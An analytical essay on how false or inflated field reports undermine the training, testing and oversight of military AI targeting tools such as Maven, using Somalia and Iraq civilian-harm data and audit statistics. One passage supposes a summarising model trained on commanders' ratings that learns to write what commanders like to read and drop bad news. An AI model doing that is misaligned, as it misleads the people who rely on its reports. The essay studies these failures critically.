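*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), from the German defence company HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes related military work as "rather theoretical" and offers three imagined cases. In one, software on a submarine leans towards classifying a fishing boat as military because of a harpoon on board. A coloured overlay shows which part of the image caused this, so the operator can reject the suggestion. An overlay would be less useful against inflated labels, because a model trained on false claims about bombed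 bridges could highlight the right bridge and still be wrong about whether it would hold a truck.

### Language models that summarise reports

A classifier trained on field reports stores the reporters' habits in its parameters. A language model that summarises reports need not be trained on them, because it receives them as input when someone requests a summary. If a unit corrects its report, the next summary can include the correction without retraining. A reader can also compare the summary with its sources if the software links each statement to a report.

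But summarizing the reports does not by itself reveal f. If ten companies each falsely claim 20 enemy dead, an accurate summary of their reports will give the total as 200. A summary may also drop details that would have made a reader suspicious, such as by shortening "About 20, area not searched" to "20 killed". If two units describe the same fight, the summary may count the dead twice or treat the claims as independent confirmation.

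Developers can also reintroduce the classifier's problem by training the language model further. If they train it on summaries that staff officers wrote, it learns to omit the doubts those officers usually left out. If they train it on commanders' ratings of its summaries, it learns to write what commanders like to read, which may not include bad news. These are inferences from how such systems work, since none of the studies cited here compared summarisers with classifiers on field reports.

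An army might also use a language model to turn written reports into data, for instance by marking each patrol as ambushed or not. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines what happens when researchers use such labels to estimate an effect. Model mistakes unrelated to the outcome usually just make the effect look smaller, but the estimate can go wrong in other ways if the mislabelled cases have unusual outcomes.

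Suppose 100 patrols are ambushed and 100 are not. The patrols that are not ambushed lose one man each on average. Half of the ambushed patrols also lose one man each and describe the fight at length, so the model marks them correctly. The other half lose five men each, and the exhausted survivors write two lines that never mention an ambush, so the model marks these 50 patrols as not ambushed. Ambushed patrols actually lose two more men on average than the others, but in the model's data they lose one man on average and the others lose 2.3. An analyst would conclude that ambushed patrols were safer, even though the model marked three-quarters of the patrols correctly and the survivors wrote nothing false.

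## Testing a system when the answers come from the field

Developers usually test a model on cases they kept out of its training. A model that has only memorised its examples does badly on these cases, but one that has learned the reporters' habitual errors can still score well, because the same reporters supplied the answers used in the test.

Suppose an army tests two models on 1,000 strikes, of which 600 succeeded and 400 failed. The crews reported 100 of the failures as successes, so the answer sheet lists 700 successes and 300 failures.

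| | Agrees with the reports | Right about the strike | False reports it repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the reports | 100% | 90% | 100 of 100 |
| Model that is always right | 90% | 100% | 0 of 100 |

The army would choose the worse model. It might also retrain the better one until it made the same mistakes as the crews. A bigger test would not help. If crews reported 100,000 strikes in the same way, the scores would still be 100 and 90 per cent.

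A score of 90 per cent is also hard to interpret by itself. If 100 of the 1,000 reports are false, a model that disagrees with 100 reports could be right about anywhere from 800 to all 1,000 strikes. It is right about all of them if it disagrees only with the false reports, and about 800 if it disagrees only with true reports and repeats all the false ones.

Investigators have to check some cases where the model and the report agree, as well as those where they disagree. Checking only the disagreements works very well with the accurate model, since each of its 100 disagreements leads to a false report. But the copying model never disagrees with a report, so investigators would have nothing to check.

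False successes do get into real records. In April 2016 the American military reported killing Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for Islamic State (ISIS), in a strike on a house in Mosul. Months later he turned up alive, under arrest after crossing from Syria into Turkey. The case appears in Azmat Khan's 2021 investigation of the air war for The New York Times, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. Until Prakash turned up, a test that used the military's report as the answer would have marked a model wrong for correctly predicting that the strike had missed him.

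### Minutes saved, targets processed and objects detected

Officials and suppliers mostly quote figures on the speed and volume of AI targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to cut the time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Twenty people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the war with Iran, information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes.

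Such figures can show that the work now takes less time and fewer people. They would be evidence about target quality only if someone had checked the targets the same way in both cases, and Kahn and colleagues describe no such check.

The number of targets generated is harder to interpret. Two law professors, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, write in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour in Iran. At that rate, it could have listed the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in 38 days in just 13 hours. Either most of the generated targets were never attacked, or "target" means something different in each figure. If twenty people split the work of reviewing 1,000 targets an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

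Detection accuracy comes closer to testing whether the software is right. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the accuracy of Maven's first generation of models was below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Those models are many years old, so the figures don't show how accurate Maven is today, but they show how much a result can depend on where the testing happens. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between missing a real vehicle and reporting one that isn't there.

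Even perfect detection would leave open the most important question, which is whether the people detected are legitimate targets. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he told the truth, the strike hit three farm workers, and a detection test would still have counted the pick as correct because there was a vehicle.

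Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, argue that armies confuse efficiency, which means saving time and labour, with efficacy, which means achieving the aim of the war. They make a similar distinction between precision and accuracy. A watch may be precise to a fraction of a second but still inaccurate because its owner set it three hours slow. They also think digital targeting leaves out whatever sensors can't measure, including why the enemy fights. The US sent "Human Terrain Teams" to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather this kind of knowledge, but they say commanders largely set it aside as remote surveillance took over.

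Barrett-Taylor and Wilde ask why, if this model of war works, Russia's defences have not collapsed and Hamas has not capitulated. That is weak evidence against a targeting tool, because a tool can work well in a war that its owner fails to win. Their distinction is more useful than this example, and it also applies to the word "precision". Dorsey and Moffett point out that a strike can count as precise if it hits what the crew aimed at. The missile that destroyed the school in Minab may have been very precise in that sense.

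People who measure speed have a reasonable case, though. A missile launcher may move within the hour, and a late strike can hit people who have since arrived. Staff could also use the time saved for checking. A spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's maker, told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

But commanders can also use the saved time for more strikes. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who studied civilian deaths, told Khan that this had happened with earlier technology: "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians." The number of minutes saved doesn't show how the time is used. An army could find out by recording how many minutes its staff spend checking each target, and how many errors they find, before and after it adopts the software.

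### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia allows a rough comparison of results before and after Maven's arrival. According to Manson, American special forces at Baledogle airbase began using Maven's AI in December 2017. Its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, compares reported harm in the two years before and after that date. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Most of the figures here come from the article by way of Bot Mutiny.

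| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier average per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. The last row of the table is based on small numbers, roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 or slightly more of 153. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in four.

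The increase in strikes began before Maven arrived, though Maven may have added to it, since one of its purposes is to find more targets. On 30 March 2017 President Trump declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in the last nine months of that year, more than in the five years from 2012 to 2016. That is nearly four a month, compared with just over six a month in Shabibi's later period. The administration also loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised deaths per strike, and they came too close to December 2017 for a comparison of two periods to separate their effects from Maven's.

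The civilian counts may also have changed in quality. Airwars collects allegations from local news, social media and other public sources, and grades how well the sources support each one. Its archive page *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from 2007 to 2025, counting only incidents that it graded "fair" or that the US confirmed. Shabibi's minimums for just four of those years add up to 104, so they probably include weaker allegations, unless Airwars has since revised its files. When The Intercept (2020) described the Airwars data, only 31 of the 61 incidents of alleged harm met the stricter standard. Including the weaker allegations would not distort the comparison if they were equally common in both periods, but the heavier bombing may have brought more reporters and more rumours.

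The most serious problem is that the Pentagon has not said which strikes used Maven. Maven's detections can explain very little of the change if it contributed to only five of the 153 strikes, but might explain a lot if it contributed to 150. The Intercept acknowledges that this makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. Its subheading is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but these data provide almost as little evidence that it increased harm.

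Bot Mutiny found no response from the Pentagon in the article. US Africa Command had answered earlier criticism from Amnesty in 2019 with a statement, quoted in Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, that 110 strikes since June 2017 had killed more than 800 terrorists without killing or injuring any civilians. The command said al-Shabaab, the armed group it was fighting, had an interest in inventing civilian deaths. It also said its assessments used intelligence methods "not available to non-military organizations", according to Hiiraan Online's *Pentagon denies causing civilian casualties in air strikes over Somalia*.

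Both points are reasonable in principle, but the command's own assessments can be wrong. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* records that in April 2019, after a year of denials, the command admitted that civilians had died in a strike the previous April. Anyone who had scored Maven against the command's assessments in March 2019 would have given it a perfect record. By the end of 2025, the US had confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimated between 91 and 167.

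Outsiders can no longer make even this comparison for new strikes. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

### Damage assessment from the air and on the ground

On 20 September 2015 the American-led coalition against ISIS posted a video of an air strike near Mosul, with a caption that called the target a car-bomb factory. The two compounds destroyed in the video were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, and the strike killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew (Khan and Gopal, *The Uncounted*, 2017). Someone labelling the video for a test could correctly mark both buildings as destroyed but could not tell from the footage that the caption was false.

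Aerial battle damage assessment is good at showing that a building has collapsed, and a large secondary explosion may suggest that the building held munitions. But aerial assessment is much worse at showing who was inside. Khan and Gopal therefore visited all 103 sites that aircraft had hit in three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had held (a small town, a suburb and a dense city neighbourhood). They interviewed witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS, and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes.

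Iraqi aircraft had carried out some of the strikes, so air force analysts in Qatar compared the 103 sites with the coalition's log. They classed 30 as probable coalition strikes because the log listed a strike within 50 metres of each site. Six of the 30 had killed civilians, at least 21 in total. When Khan and Gopal widened the limit to 600 metres, they matched 65 strikes, of which 15 had killed at least 54 civilians. With either limit, about one strike in five had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157.

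With only 30 strikes, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 8 and 39 per cent, but even 8 per cent is twelve times the coalition's rate. Some of the gap may arise because all three areas were settlements, while the coalition's total presumably includes strikes on open country. But Khan and Gopal also left out western Mosul, where the toll may have been highest, and everything after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained the power to call in strikes.

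They also found strikes missing from the log, although an officer had told them that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. The coalition had published a video of a direct hit on a water plant in the town of Qaiyara, but the nearest strike in the log was 600 metres from the plant. A test that drew its cases from the log would leave such strikes out.

For Khan's 2021 investigation, The New York Times obtained 1,311 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. Military investigators had visited the site in one of these cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. They judged 216 of the reports credible. Khan went to the sites of 60 of those, and in 35 cases she could find both the exact point of impact and people who had been there.

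| | Pentagon's files | Sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Military mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% |
| Military failed to detect civilians | about 20% | 37% |
| Children among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

The site visits cover a fairly small, non-random sample of strikes, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The investigation also found that when the military's finding had started from a ground investigation by journalists or a human rights group, its death toll roughly matched theirs. In the other credible cases, Khan counted nearly twice as many dead as the military had. This comparison is more informative than the percentages, and it suggests that the official figures were low largely because nobody had gone to the sites to ask about deaths.

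Video evidence often missed civilian deaths because the footage was too short. After a strike on the Zerai district of Mosul in January 2017, the military had 1 minute and 22 seconds of footage, saw no civilian casualties and dismissed the report. In 2020, after years of inquiries from the newspaper, the Pentagon accepted that sixteen civilians had died. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed building because they feared a second strike, so a short video could end before anyone carried out a body.

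In July 2016, a special operations task force reported killing 85 ISIS fighters at Tokhar in Syria. Its own full investigation concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among them. Khan's interviews and other records put the number of dead villagers at more than 120, and survivors said there had been no sign of ISIS near the four houses where they sheltered. Testers would record this strike as a major success or as one of the worst failures of the war, depending on which account they believed. As at Tokhar, the unit that carried out a strike often also investigated it, so a record could go through a formal inquiry without independent review.

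Ground investigators make mistakes too. Witnesses may hide the fact that fighters were present, and evidence disappears in the months before anyone arrives. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, argued in 2017 that its critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. That was a fairer criticism of remote counts than of Khan and Gopal's visits. Captain Bill Urban, Central Command's spokesman, told Khan that investigators might be unable to reach sites in hostile territory. That is true, but it doesn't make the aerial evidence more reliable. Air force general Jeffrey Harrigian told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth required "a combination of both".

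The military does sometimes accept high civilian death counts. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (August 2026) described a Pentagon report on strikes in Yemen in 2025. Airwars had already documented each of those strikes individually.

### Human review and the West Point experiment

Officers usually review what the software recommends, but they can catch its mistakes only if they have other information to check it against. An officer who relies on the same 100 false reports as the model will approve the same 100 mistakes, however careful he is.

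He doesn't always need new evidence. In November 2015 American operators watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building in Ramadi, and forces then struck the building. Analysts in Qatar later studied the 17 minutes of grainy footage on a 62-inch screen and concluded that the object was a small person, apparently a child. They had the same video as the operators, but a better screen and no attack to carry out. In Zerai, the 82 seconds of film didn't show the dead, so no analyst could have found them there.

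People may defer to software even when the evidence is in front of them. Kahn and colleagues tested this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, using the wing taper, the wing tips and the tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers made some of the advice wrong at random. They analysed accuracy only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide.

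Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These totals seem to include rounds where the AI was right. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and familiarity with AI, the researchers estimate that cadets had an 8.3 per cent chance of following the AI when it was wrong, and the public an 18.2 per cent chance.

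By the researchers' count, the two groups rejected correct advice in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds. I don't think this means they distrusted AI in nearly half of all cases.

The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about four-ninths of those rounds, or roughly 524, included AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who sensibly kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

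The result on wrong advice is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, little better than guessing. The gap on wrong advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets were volunteers from one country and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

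The experiment may also understate how much officers would trust a good system. About half the advice was wrong, so participants had many chances to notice that it was unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found people make more of these mistakes when automation is consistently accurate. An officer whose software has been right 200 times in a row may barely check the next recommendation.

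Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was sound. But if an army told cadets that a model had scored 100 per cent against the crews' reports, the same habit would lead them to trust the wrong model.

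### Tests that could reveal the errors

A more informative test needs answers from people who did not write the reports. Testers could draw strikes at random, preferably from records of weapons released, since the coalition's strike log had gaps. Investigators would then establish what happened without seeing the crew's report or the model's answer, visiting the site where possible. They should be free to answer "unknown". If they settle 150 of 200 cases and the model is right about 135 of those, its accuracy over all 200 lies between 67.5 and 92.5 per cent, depending on how many of the 50 unsettled cases it got right.

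Testers should also measure how often the model repeats a report that the investigators found to be false. In the example of the 1,000 strikes, this rate is 100 per cent for the copying model and zero for the accurate one, so it distinguishes the two models much more clearly than their accuracy scores do.

An average can hide a unit or region where the system fails. If ten units carry out equal numbers of strikes, and a model is right about 95 per cent of the strikes by each of nine units but only 45 per cent of those by the tenth, its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. Reporting results separately for each unit or region would reveal the problem, but each needs enough cases. A model that is right about 18 of one unit's 20 strikes could have a true accuracy from about 68 to 99 per cent. Developers could also train a model without data from one region and then test it there to see how well it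 works on new terrain.

A command could test whether the software itself changes the number of civilian deaths by introducing it in stages. Africa Command could have given Maven to a randomly chosen half of its targeting teams in December 2017 and to the rest a year later. Both halves would have worked under the same rules against the same enemy. But reliably detecting a rise from 14 to 20 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians would have taken about 600 strikes in each group, four times as many as Airwars counted in the two years after Maven arrived.

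Trials with planted errors can produce results much faster and without real strikes. Testers copy the target database and falsify some entries whose true answers they know, for instance by relabelling a working clinic as an arms depot. Teams then process the copy in an exercise, some with the software and some without, and some in an hour and others in a day. If teams with the software catch 12 of 20 planted errors and teams without it catch 16, the software has made the review worse, even if it halved the time.

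The planted errors should be rare, perhaps 20 in 1,000 entries, because officers who expect a mistake on every page will check more carefully than they do at work. Some should be detectable only with outside evidence, such as a recent photograph, to test whether reviewers look for it. Testers should also count the correct targets that teams reject, since a team could catch every error by rejecting everything. The main weakness of these trials is that testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. They can find others in investigations like Khan's, where the false entries included two family homes recorded as a car-bomb factory.

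## Correcting reports and deciding how much weight to give them

Investigators who find false reports in a sample still have to decide what to do with the reports they didn't check. Discarding them would lose any accurate information they contain, but using them unchanged would repeat the errors. Officers and analysts faced this problem in Afghanistan, and several of them described during the war what was going wrong.

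### Changing who reports

The most direct remedy is to take the reporting away from people who gain from a good result. HES/70 took only the scoring away from the advisers, who still supplied the answers. To go further, an army would need observers whose promotions don't depend on the unit or its commander.

Outside observers know less about the area, though. A lieutenant who walks through a market every week will notice that half the traders have gone, while an observer who visits once may see a busy morning. The observer may also need the unit's vehicles and guards to get there, which lets the unit's officers choose his route and the villagers he meets.

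Using independent reporters also doesn't help when people invent answers because they have too many forms to fill in. White (2017), in *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan*, found that headquarters overwhelmed field staff with requests for information, and some staff made up results to "satisfy the beast". An outsider given as many forms might do the same, so asking for less information is the better remedy.

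Choosing measures requires some thought about what to drop. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken*, describes six weeks in 2010 as an adviser to a Marine command. Some teams told him they collected every measure they could think of, "just in case". Others dropped whatever looked hard to collect without asking whether it mattered or telling the commander, who then had no way of knowing what was missing.

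### An audit of 200 reports

Independent observers can take an audit sample, a random subset of reports that they compare with better evidence, rather than check every report. Suppose an army has 10,000 reports, of which 7,000 claim success, and auditors draw 200 at random.

| | Checked | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed success | 140 | 112 | 28 |
| Claimed failure | 60 | 57 | 3 |

One in five of the claimed successes was really a failure, and one in twenty of the claimed failures was really a success. The corrected success rate is

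0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.575

or 57.5 per cent instead of 70. Another random 200 would give a slightly different answer. The usual 95 per cent margin for that is

1.96 × √(0.70² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 140 + 0.30² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 60) ≈ 0.049

so the true rate probably lies within about 5 points of 57.5 per cent.

The 9,800 unchecked reports help despite the inflation. If the auditors had visited the same 200 operations without any reports, their margin of error would have been almost 7 points. They would have needed nearly 390 visits to get it down to 5.

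The audit also supplies f, the share of failures that units report as successes, which developers need to correct a model's training data. The sample contains 85 real failures, and units reported 28 of them as successes, so f is about 33 per cent. Analysts can easily confuse f with the share of claimed successes that were false, which is 20 per cent. Putting 20 per cent into the simple correction formula by mistake would give a success rate of 62.5 per cent.

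Two hundred checks are enough to estimate the rate for the army as a whole but not to rank its units. With fifty units, the auditors would have about four reports from each. Checking twenty per unit would take five times as many visits and still leave each unit's rate uncertain by about 15 percentage points.

Audits can also discourage false reports. If auditors check 2 per cent of reports at random, a commander who files ten false reports has an 18 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked. With fifty false reports, the chance rises to 64 per cent. The penalty needs care, because officers might stop reporting doubtful operations at all if any error could end a career.

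### When auditors cannot reach the worst places

The calculation assumes that the auditors settle every case they draw. Suppose they can't reach 40 of the 140 claimed successes because the enemy controls the roads. Suppose also that 16 of these 40 are false, compared with 12 of the other 100, because false claims are safer to make where auditors can't check them.

Auditors who leave out the 40 will conclude that 12 per cent of claimed successes are false and that the true success rate is 63.1 per cent. Their margin of error will still be about 5 points, too narrow to include the correct rate of 57.5 per cent. Drawing 2,000 reports instead of 200 would narrow the margin to about 1.5 points but would not correct the estimate.

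Counting the 40 as unknown would be more honest. If all of them are false, the success rate in the sample is 45.5 per cent, and if all are true it is 65.5 per cent. That range is too wide to be much use, but the auditors can narrow it by choosing ten of the 40 at random and making a serious effort to reach them, which would improve the estimate more than another hundred easy visits. If four of the ten turn out to be false, the estimate returns to 57.5 per cent, with a wider margin of error.

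Such visits can get people killed, as the missions to count bodies in Vietnam did. A commander may reasonably decide that a visit isn't worth the risk. The next best evidence is satellite images or interviews with people who have left the area. If those don't answer the question, he has to work with the wide range. Units will learn where auditors don't go, so the share of false reports from those places may rise.

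### Comparing sources that don't share an origin

Comparing existing sources is cheaper than sending auditors. If two sources are each wrong about one event in five, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about only one event in 25. But if both relied on the same patrol's radio call, they will both be wrong about one event in five, and their agreement is no more reliable than either source alone.

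Sources on different subjects can also help explain each other. White points out that a fall in roadside bombs could mean that the insurgents had left, or only that American patrols had moved to quieter areas. Suppose recorded bomb attacks fall from 40 to 20 a month while patrols fall from 400 to 100. Attacks per patrol have doubled, although the monthly chart shows an improvement.

Few people in Afghanistan could make this comparison. Jonathan Schroden, an analyst who had worked on assessments in both Iraq and Afghanistan, described the problem in *Why Operations Assessments Fail* (2011). Many people tracked the enemy, far fewer tracked civilians, and hardly anyone collected data on what the coalition's own troops were doing. The analysts trained for that work were mostly busy writing assessments.

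Two lists of the same kind of event can be used to estimate how many events both miss. Suppose army reports list 60 attacks on villages, a hospital's records list 50, and 30 appear in both. The army's reports contain 30 of the hospital's 50, or 60 per cent. If they also contain 60 per cent of all attacks, the total is 100. The two lists together cover 80 different attacks, so 20 are on neither. This works only if the hospital's chance of recording an attack doesn't depend on whether the army recorded it. Large attacks near a main road are likely to be on both lists, which makes the overlap too big and the estimated total too low.

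### Keeping the text and showing the doubt

Comparisons are much easier if the original wording is kept. Downes-Martin found one assessment that described the Afghan police as "nearly 100 percent filled". The force had far too few officers and sergeants, but a surplus of patrolmen hid the shortage. Staffs also commonly coded answers from one to five and averaged the codes. He compares this to adding a major (pay grade 4) and a captain (pay grade 3) to get a brigadier general (pay grade 7).

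An average can also hide a division within a district. One staff proposed rating a district as neutral if half of its people actively supported the government and the other half actively supported the insurgents. A short sentence saying that the district was split would have been correct.

Senior commanders asked for written or spoken explanations, but their staffs usually didn't store these in searchable form, so the colours and codes were easier to find than the reasons for them. Keeping the text next to each code would let a later analyst correct the code or notice a warning. Storing the text costs very little, but at five minutes each, 10,000 reports would take one person more than 800 hours to read. A headquarters therefore still needs numbers to decide which reports to read.

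The last step is to tell the commander how uncertain the result is. Downes-Martin saw a dashboard with boxes for "improving", "static" and "declining" but none for an unknown trend. The officer in charge explained, "The military does not like to admit we do not know." The officer said staff ticked one of the three boxes and added a caveat, but Downes-Martin doubted that anyone remembered the caveats.

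He also saw officers claim trends from small changes in opinion polls. The pollsters gave margins of error of about 3 points for the whole country, 5 for a region and 10 for a district. His rule of thumb was to ignore any change smaller than twice the margin, or 20 points in a district. That is stricter than necessary, because the margin of error for the difference between two independent district polls is about 14 points. But even a 14-point threshold would exclude many of the changes an optimistic officer would want to report.

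If the auditors above settled all 200 cases, the commander should see a range of "53 to 62 per cent". If they couldn't reach 40 of the sites, he should see how many they missed and a range at least as wide as 45 to 66 per cent. He may still remember only the higher figure. The staff also have a reason to narrow a wide range, because it can look like poor work.

### A model of reporters who respond

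These corrections treat the amount of inflation as fixed, but it depends partly on what headquarters does with the reports. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) shows that a decision-maker can sometimes make better decisions by promising to rely on the data less.

Their model is general, but it fits a headquarters that scores its units. Each unit has a natural action, n, which is the figure it would report if nothing depended on it. Headquarters wants to know n. Each unit also has a gaming ability, g, which determines how much it inflates its report when something does depend on it. Headquarters chooses the weight, b, that it gives to the reports. The reported figure is then

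x = n + s × b × g

where s is larger if the stakes are higher or the figure is easier to manipulate. Headquarters scores each unit at b × x plus a constant, and tries to minimise the squared difference between that score and n.

Inflation does harm because g varies between units. If every unit had the same g, headquarters could subtract the same amount from every report. A high figure may come from a good unit or from a commander who is good at inflating, and putting more weight on the reports makes the two harder to tell apart.

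Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which n and g vary equally and independently, and s is 1. Their formula gives these errors, on a scale where 1 is the error from giving every unit the same average score:

| What headquarters does | Weight on reports | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reports | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes that nobody will inflate | 1 | 1.00 |
| Adjusts until the weight suits the reports | 0.68 | 0.32 |
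| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The naive headquarters studies reports written when nothing depended on them, finds them accurate, and gives later reports full weight. Units then inflate their reports so much that the headquarters would do equally well by ignoring them.

A more careful headquarters re-estimates the weight from the new reports and gets 0.5. Units then inflate their reports less, so the next estimate rises to 0.8. The following estimates are 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68. The economists call this a fixed point because it is the best weight for the reports that units send in response to it. Developers who repeatedly retrain a model on the latest reports would go through a similar process.

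A weight of 0.59 does better than 0.68, even though 0.68 already makes the best use of the reports, because a lower weight makes every unit inflate a little less. Since 0.68 is the best use, moving slightly below it adds almost no error from underusing the reports. Between 0.68 and 0.59, that error rises from zero to only 0.03, while the error from uninformative reports falls from 0.32 to 0.26.

Keeping the promise is harder. With a weight of 0.59, the reports become more accurate, and headquarters could then score that batch better by using 0.74. If it switches, units will expect it to do so again and will inflate their reports accordingly. An army that replaces its commanders every year may struggle to make such a promise, since the next commander can ignore it.

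In this example, noticing the inflation removes two-thirds of the error, and commitment removes about 9 per cent of what remains. Commitment can matter much more if the weakest units are also the best at gaming. In one extreme case like this, the best committed weight is nearly perfect while the fixed point is almost useless.

Frankel and Kartik call their model deliberately stylised, and they consider only rules in which the score rises in a straight line with the report. They didn't measure how reporters behave in any real organisation. The model also needs one decision-maker whose choices matter to the people reporting. MACV could have promised to discount body counts, but officers would still have inflated them if promotion boards, Congress and the press kept using them.

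The result can reverse if headquarters wants more of the activity it measures. If it gives less weight to patrol reports, units might report more honestly but also patrol less. The result can also reverse if the ability to game a measure is useful in itself, as when the students who prepare best for an entrance test also work hardest afterwards.

The practical advice for an army is probably about how to weight several measures together. Frankel and Kartik suggest reducing the weight most on the measures that are easiest to manipulate. In Vietnam, that would have meant relying less on body counts than on captured weapons, at least until units started saving up captured rifles to report later.

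### Hiding the scoring rule

Headquarters could also keep its rule secret. MACV kept the probabilities in HES/70 secret, but advisers could still guess which answers looked better. Units can learn a secret rule by watching who gets promoted. Secrecy also prevents people outside headquarters from pointing out that a rule is foolish.

Another option is to add randomness. Frankel and Kartik cite related studies, including one on the benefits of noisy tests and one by Ederer, Holden and Meyer on how randomised rewards can reduce gaming and improve effort. An army could announce three measures and draw one by lot at the end of each month. A commander who cared only about his average score would respond as if each measure had a third of the weight, so the lottery would improve on fixed equal weights only if commanders disliked risk. Headquarters would also ignore two-thirds of its information every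 month.

A random audit has fewer drawbacks because headquarters can publish the rule and the penalty, and units are uncertain only about which reports the auditors will choose.

### Written judgement from the field

Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine officer, thought better corrections would not make centrally compiled figures reliable. Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), a notice of his monograph on counterinsurgency, quotes the monograph's complaint about "overreliance on aggregated quantitative" data. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Embracing the Fog of War*, a review, explains his reasoning. American doctrine leaves much of counterinsurgency to local units because what works in one valley may fail in the next, but the assessment system adds up counts from every valley. Connable found that in Vietnam and Afghanistan the system failed in choosing what to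 count, in producing accurate and consistent numbers, and in interpreting them.

The reviewer thinks Connable could have gone further. Suppose that roadside bombs increase in two otherwise identical hamlets. In one, the insurgents are making a last effort before they leave, and in the other they are establishing themselves. Even if every bomb is counted correctly, the total combines an improving situation with a worsening one.

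Connable recommended written assessments that keep the local context. Schroden agreed, and specified that they both meant something closer to a research paper than to "written opinion", with an argument about progress and the facts and sources to support it. Readers could then follow up a doubtful claim, which they can't do when the assessment is a yellow circle on a slide.

Afghanistan provides plenty of evidence against centrally compiled figures. Schroden reports that even a former head of the coalition's assessment group had said "Our metrics suck." Many staffs copied an army manual that showed how to take weighted averages of numbers in different units. According to White, national measures hid local differences, and maps coloured by stability gave an incomplete or wrong picture.

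But the evidence on local methods is also discouraging. White found that organisations in the same area used different methods, based on different ideas of progress, which caused great confusion. Attendees at one NATO conference listed more than twenty separate assessments of the whole campaign. Turnover added to the confusion, because methods changed when people left.

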